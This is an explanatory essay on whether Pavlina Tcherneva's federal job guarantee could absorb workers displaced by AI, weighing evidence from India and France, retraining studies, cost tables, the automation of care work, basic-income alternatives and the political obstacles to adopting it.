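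Someone whose occupation has disappeared may also need the program to last for decades. India's rural job guarantee, which dates from a 2005 law, promised each household 100 days of paid work a year on projects such as wells, ponds and roads. Many people who wanted the work could not get it. But in a large experiment in Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues found that running the program better raised poor households' earnings by 14 percent, mostly through higher wages and employment in private work. This is some of the best evidence for Tcherneva's view that a public job offer forces private employers to improve theirs.

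In December 2025 India's parliament replaced its rural job guarantee law. The new version promises 125 days of work, but the national government sets a budget for each state, and most states must pay 40 percent of the cost. A state that is short of money now has a reason to turn people away. Tcherneva wants the federal government to pay for the US program to avoid this.

France has tried something closer to Tcherneva's plan. Since 2017, nonprofit companies in selected zones have offered permanent minimum-wage jobs to people who have been out of work for at least a year. The workers do tasks such as recycling, repairs and errands for elderly residents. In 2025 France's national audit court put the public cost at about €28,000 a year for each full-time job. Tcherneva's 2026 paper cites the zones as an example of how to sustain a job guarantee, but France has treated them as an experiment, and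 the 2020 law that expanded them authorized them for only five more years.

### What about a displaced professional?

At the 2018 wage of $15 an hour, Dana would take a pay cut of $3 an hour. An accountant who had earned $60 an hour would lose $45 an hour, or $40 at the $20 base wage Tcherneva mentioned in 2026, and might not be able to cover the mortgage.

In 2018 Tcherneva wrote that the program did not aim to provide well-paid work for engineers, accountants or managers. They could join at the base wage, but she expected few would, because they usually find new jobs sooner and have savings to live on. Wray and colleagues opposed paying skilled participants more, since the program would then compete with private employers for them. Both arguments depend on private employers soon wanting to hire these workers. If AI did most accounting, an unemployed accountant could run out of savings before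 finding a job.

In her 2026 paper, Tcherneva offers professionals more. She wants to rebuild public agencies "at every skill level", and points out that the Food and Drug Administration has 433 inspectors for more than 220,000 food facilities and thousands of drug and medical device plants. An accountant might retrain for a job like that and earn the going rate. But Tcherneva seems to guarantee only a job at the base wage, so the agency could still hire someone else.

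Retraining has a mixed record. In a large American trial of federally funded job centers, some people could get money for training as well as help with their job search. Two and a half years later, they earned no more than people who had received only job search help. Benjamin Hyman found better results in 2018 for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some government investigators approved claims for retraining more readily than others, so luck partly determined who got it. Workers who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who didn't, but by the end of that period their yearly earnings were no higher.

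The most successful training programs have prepared people for specific jobs that local employers need to fill. In 2022 Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that the training raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the following year. However, these programs select applicants for basic skills and motivation, while a job guarantee has to take everyone. One advantage of Tcherneva's plan is that people would earn a wage while they learned.

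Even successful retraining might not restore an accountant's income. Care is one of the main fields Tcherneva wants to train people for, but the typical American home care aide earned about $17 an hour in 2024, less than the program's $20 base wage. Newly trained aides would have little reason to leave the program unless care employers raised their pay. Medicaid pays for much of the country's home care, so the government would have to fund many of those raises too.

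## Would it still work if the lost jobs never came back?

A buffer stock of workers shrinks when private employers start hiring again. In an opinion piece for Basic Income News, Michael Lewis, who teaches social work at Hunter College in New York, pointed out that the buffer stock idea treats unemployment as the result of periodic downturns, whereas automation could bring a steady, permanent decline in many kinds of work (Lewis, 2017). He asked, "Would government indefinitely hire all those who've lost their jobs to machines?"

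In the earlier example of 100 workers, 6 are in the program. If software removes two ordinary jobs a year and nothing replaces them, the program employs 26 people after ten years and 46 after twenty. It also stops steadying the economy in the usual way, because an AI boom could raise profits and cut jobs at the same time, making the program grow when it would normally shrink. This wouldn't necessarily cause inflation, since displaced workers would have less to spend than before and machines would be producing more.

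The base wage could make the program larger still. If software does a bookkeeper's work for $12 an hour, few employers will pay a person $20 to do it. Some bookkeepers who would otherwise accept $12 would take the public job instead. Tcherneva would welcome that, because she wants badly paid jobs to disappear, but the size of the program would then depend partly on the price of software.

A job can also disappear for good without leaving later generations short of work. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on telephone operators. When phone companies automated switchboards, younger people found other professions, but the operators suffered. A job guarantee could have employed the operators and shrunk as they retired. Lewis's objection applies fully only if the next generation cannot find work either.

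### Her earlier answer, and the evidence so far

Tcherneva earlier argued that new jobs would appear, that useful work is abundant, and that the program would peak at about 10 percent of the labor force, or 17 million people today. Tcherneva suggested in 2018 that if the program grew too big, the government could move people into private work with tax cuts, subsidies, faster training and job placement. These tools help only if employers are close to hiring. A subsidy of $5 an hour might save a $20-an-hour job from a machine that costs $16 an hour, but not from one that costs $2.

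Her budget rules also assume that enrollment goes down as well as up. Congress would base each year's budget on a rolling average of earlier spending, and add emergency money after sudden layoffs, as it does after hurricanes. Suppose the average covers three years and the program grows by 2 million people a year. The basic budget would be 4 million places short every year. Congress would have to vote for extra money each time, and if it refused, some people would have to wait for the jobs they had been guaranteed.

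The historical record so far supports Tcherneva. Multiplier Effect's *Are More Jobs the Answer?* replies to a writer who thought robots meant there would never again be enough jobs, and notes that economists have considered this possibility since at least the early 19th century. Tawil's Carnegie Endowment paper, *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), reports that 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

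The evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is unclear. Tawil cites a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25, which found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to others. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates explain the timing better. A researcher writing in The Argument, who studies the question with Molly Kinder of Brookings, has found no mass disruption so far. These studies cover a period when AI was much weaker than it is now, so they provide little evidence about the next few years.

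Forecasters who follow AI research expect faster change. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast is about AI's ability, and companies would still need time to reorganize around the technology. Tcherneva's 10 percent is a reasonable guess for an ordinary recession, but she has not published an estimate for the economy these forecasters expect.

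### The 2026 revision

In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva gives up her earlier view that the program should be as small as possible. A small program made sense, she writes, when it was a temporary stop beside a well-staffed public sector, which the United States no longer has. Its first goal would now be to staff services such as childcare, clinics and schools, and its second would be to find work at once for anyone else who wants it. By doing both, the program would set a labor standard, a minimum package of pay, hours, benefits and conditions that every employer would have to match. An Uber driver, for example, could leave for a job with regular hours driving for a meals-on-wheels service.

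AI is only one pressure among several. Tcherneva's main reasons are precarious work and cuts to public agencies, most recently by the Department of Government Efficiency under President Trump. She also learned from Argentina and elsewhere that guaranteed jobs and ordinary public jobs are often hard to tell apart in practice.

The revision still answers much of Lewis's question. A program that exists to run clinics and childcare centers does not have to shrink when business recovers. A large permanent staff would even be an advantage, because elderly people could keep the same carers through booms and slumps. Tcherneva also wants the government to create jobs in towns where the only factory has closed, which is permanent job loss on a small scale.

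But the new plan weakens the fixed wage that is supposed to hold down inflation. Suppose the program hires accountants at a going rate of $45 an hour and private firms then raise their offer to $50. The program has to match that or lose its staff. Only the jobs at the wage floor would still work as a buffer stock, and Tcherneva does not estimate how many there would be. If AI took over most accounting, the going rate might fall instead, and a promise to pay it would be worth less to the accountants.

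Protecting existing public employees also becomes harder. In 2018 Tcherneva wanted the government to fund only projects that did not displace current workers. A city might pay a librarian $30 an hour from local taxes. When the librarian retires, the city could leave the post empty and request a worker from the job guarantee, whose wages the federal government pays. An inspector can spot this if guaranteed jobs are clearly separate from regular public jobs, but Tcherneva now says a clear separation is neither possible nor necessary. Paying the going rate would stop the city from replacing the librarian with someone cheaper, but the city could still shift the cost to the federal government.

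### What would a very large program cost?

If 30 percent of a US labor force of about 170 million needed places in the program, it would have to employ 51 million people, more than twice as many as federal, state and local governments combined employ now. At $20 an hour, each worker would earn $41,600 a year. Benefits and materials, at Tcherneva's 2018 rates, would bring the annual cost per worker to $62,400. The table assumes a GDP of $32 trillion, roughly the current level.

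| Share of labor force | People in the program | Gross cost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8.5 million | $0.5 trillion | 1.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 17 million | $1.1 trillion | 3.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 51 million | $3.2 trillion | 9.9 percent |

The 30 percent figure is an illustration, but some politicians fear larger losses. Tawil notes that Senator Bernie Sanders's office has warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years.

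At this size, the program would cost about as much as paying every American adult $1,000 a month, so it would lose one of its main advantages over a basic income. But each person out of work would still get $41,600 a year and benefits, instead of $12,000 under a basic income.

These are gross costs. Participants would pay some tax, claim less from other programs and produce useful services, but the government would lose the taxes on their old salaries. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, points out in its economic policy framework that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital. At invented tax rates of 25 percent on wages and 15 percent on profits, the government would lose $100 billion a year if $1 trillion moved from wages to profits. If the program paid going rates and 10 million of the 51 million earned $40 an hour instead of $20, the bill would rise by another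 $624 billion.

GDP would change too. Anthropic's framework mentions economists' scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. In a $64 trillion economy, the same program would take only 5 percent of GDP, so the country could easily produce what the participants needed. But the participants would make up 30 percent of the labor force, and their wages would equal 3.3 percent of national output. To share in the growth, they would need a base wage that rose with it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying a basic income to total output or capital for a similar reason. Tcherneva could do the same with the base wage, but the wage would no longer be a fixed price.

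### Would care and environmental work stay human?

Tcherneva's argument depends on there being plenty of work that machines will not take over. How much there is will depend on what machines can do and what work people want other people to do.

Office work is the least secure. AI can already do most of the record-keeping and many of the phone calls that Dana, the invented call-center agent, would take on in the program. The city could still employ Dana, but Dana would know the job existed only because the city had chosen not to use the software. This could weaken Dana's sense of being useful, which is one of the best reasons to offer people jobs instead of cash.

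Few people mind whether a person or a machine plants a tree. Jobs like clearing vacant lots and insulating old houses are safe from automation for now, mainly because robots are expensive and work poorly in cramped or uneven places. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) predicts that the cost of robots will be the main limit on automating manual work. A program worker costs $24 an hour in wages and benefits, so a robot that did the same work for $10 an hour would put pressure on any city with a tight budget to replace its workers.

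Hands-on care is safer from automation, because bathing someone or calming a frightened child takes dexterity and trust. Japan has tried harder than almost any other country to automate it. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found in 2021 that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers than similar homes without them. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff in one home try out a lifting machine, a robot seal and a humanoid that led exercises, and concluded that the robots made extra work. But both studies cover machines from the 2010s, and robots have improved since then.

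Care that is mostly talking is easier to automate. In a 2025 Dartmouth College trial, people with depression used a therapy chatbot for four weeks. Their symptoms fell by about half on average, a bigger improvement than among people on a waiting list. Many patients might still prefer a human therapist, but some would choose a chatbot that is cheap and available at night.

Voters can also use the law to reserve work for people. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). This supports Tcherneva's remark that robots cannot vote. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* recommends licensing and minimum staffing rules for teaching and care, which would create more jobs. These would be ordinary jobs, open only to qualified applicants, so they would not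 help everyone.

The need for care is also limited. One adult for every three of the roughly 18 million American children under five would take 6 million workers. An extra assistant for every 20 pupils in public schools would take another 2.5 million. Together these generous plans would employ 5 percent of the labor force, including many people who already work in childcare. Tcherneva is probably right that there is enough useful work for a program of the size she first had in mind. Finding it for 51 million people would be far harder. Shorter hours, which she mentions as a possible addition, would spread the work among more people, but they would need a higher hourly wage to live on their pay.

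### Jobs or cash, if human work loses its value

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs model an economy in which machines drive down wages. A planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides who works and who gets what income. As human work loses value, the planner phases it out, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. If an hour of someone's work adds $3 of output, but that person would give up $10 to have the hour free, everyone can be better off if the person stops working.

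A job guarantee would do almost the reverse, because its base-wage jobs would go mainly to people whose work employers value least. Tcherneva can reply that joining is voluntary, though it is less so for someone whose unemployment benefit has run out and who may have no other income. Korinek and Juelfs accept that a government might encourage work if it brings wider benefits, such as social connections or political stability, but in the long run they would prefer to find other ways to provide these. AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI* describes their paper as recommending a basic income.

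*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also says that some form of basic income may become necessary if machines do nearly all work, but warns that it is expensive and could reduce the supply of labor. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for spending the gains from AI on guaranteed jobs instead, because a basic income might leave a "meaning vacuum". The disagreement is partly about how many people would feel that vacuum. A modest basic income alongside a job guarantee would let people decide for themselves whether to work, but would cost more than either policy alone.

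### Would a government do it?

In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued that business leaders would resist permanent full employment even though it would raise their profits. He thought a government has to keep business confident when jobs depend on private investment, but has less need to do so if it can create jobs itself. Business leaders also dislike public spending that competes with them, and they would lose the power they get from workers' fear of being fired. *Jobs for All* describes how the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Farm Bureau Federation fought full employment in the 1940s and won.

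AI could weaken this resistance, because a company with few employees has less reason to worry about worker discipline. But it would also weaken workers, since people no company needs cannot go on strike. Employers that still depend on low-paid staff, such as delivery companies and nursing homes, would have as much reason to object as before.

Tcherneva does not mention Kalecki in her 2026 paper, but she agrees that the program would put pressure on employers and calls this "a feature, not a bug". She admits that the plan is a political nonstarter for now, but says that the New Deal programs and Plan Jefes also came after periods when such policies had looked impossible. Both followed an economic collapse that left at least a fifth of the workforce unemployed. If AI removes jobs gradually, there may never be a single moment that forces Congress to act.

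The main policy packages of 2026 give public jobs a small role or none. Tawil recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and practical training. AI Frontiers mentions job guarantees as "transitional public employment" for the near term, then relies on shared ownership of capital and free basic services. Tcherneva, by contrast, wants a permanent program. Brookings puts publicly guaranteed employment among ideas at best on the margins of American debate, but says they could quickly become mainstream.

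Anthropic's framework comes closer to her position. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, the government would pay higher benefits to unemployed people who took jobs in understaffed fields such as elder care and ecosystem restoration. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would invest much more in work with people and communities, but would not promise anyone a job. Anthropic also warns that some measures could do harm if work stayed scarce, because they would tie income more tightly to employment. A job guarantee would also tie income to employment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells the technology that may cause the layoffs.

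A job guarantee does have one practical advantage over most of these plans. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in a 2026 paper on AI and the federal budget, argue that policies that work in many scenarios would be especially valuable. Under Anthropic's plan, officials would have to judge whether a rise in unemployment is temporary or permanent. A job guarantee would hire anyone who applied, as long as Congress kept funding it.

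That may be difficult even with sympathetic politicians in charge. Democrats won the House in November 2026. Representative Ayanna Pressley, who had reintroduced the job guarantee resolution two months earlier, then published a 13-point agenda for the new majority. The points described in Fox News' *‘Squad’ member announces ‘Majority Priorities’ including reparations, abolishing ICE after blue wave* (2026) include Medicare for All, childcare, paid leave and a halt to data centers, but not a job guarantee.
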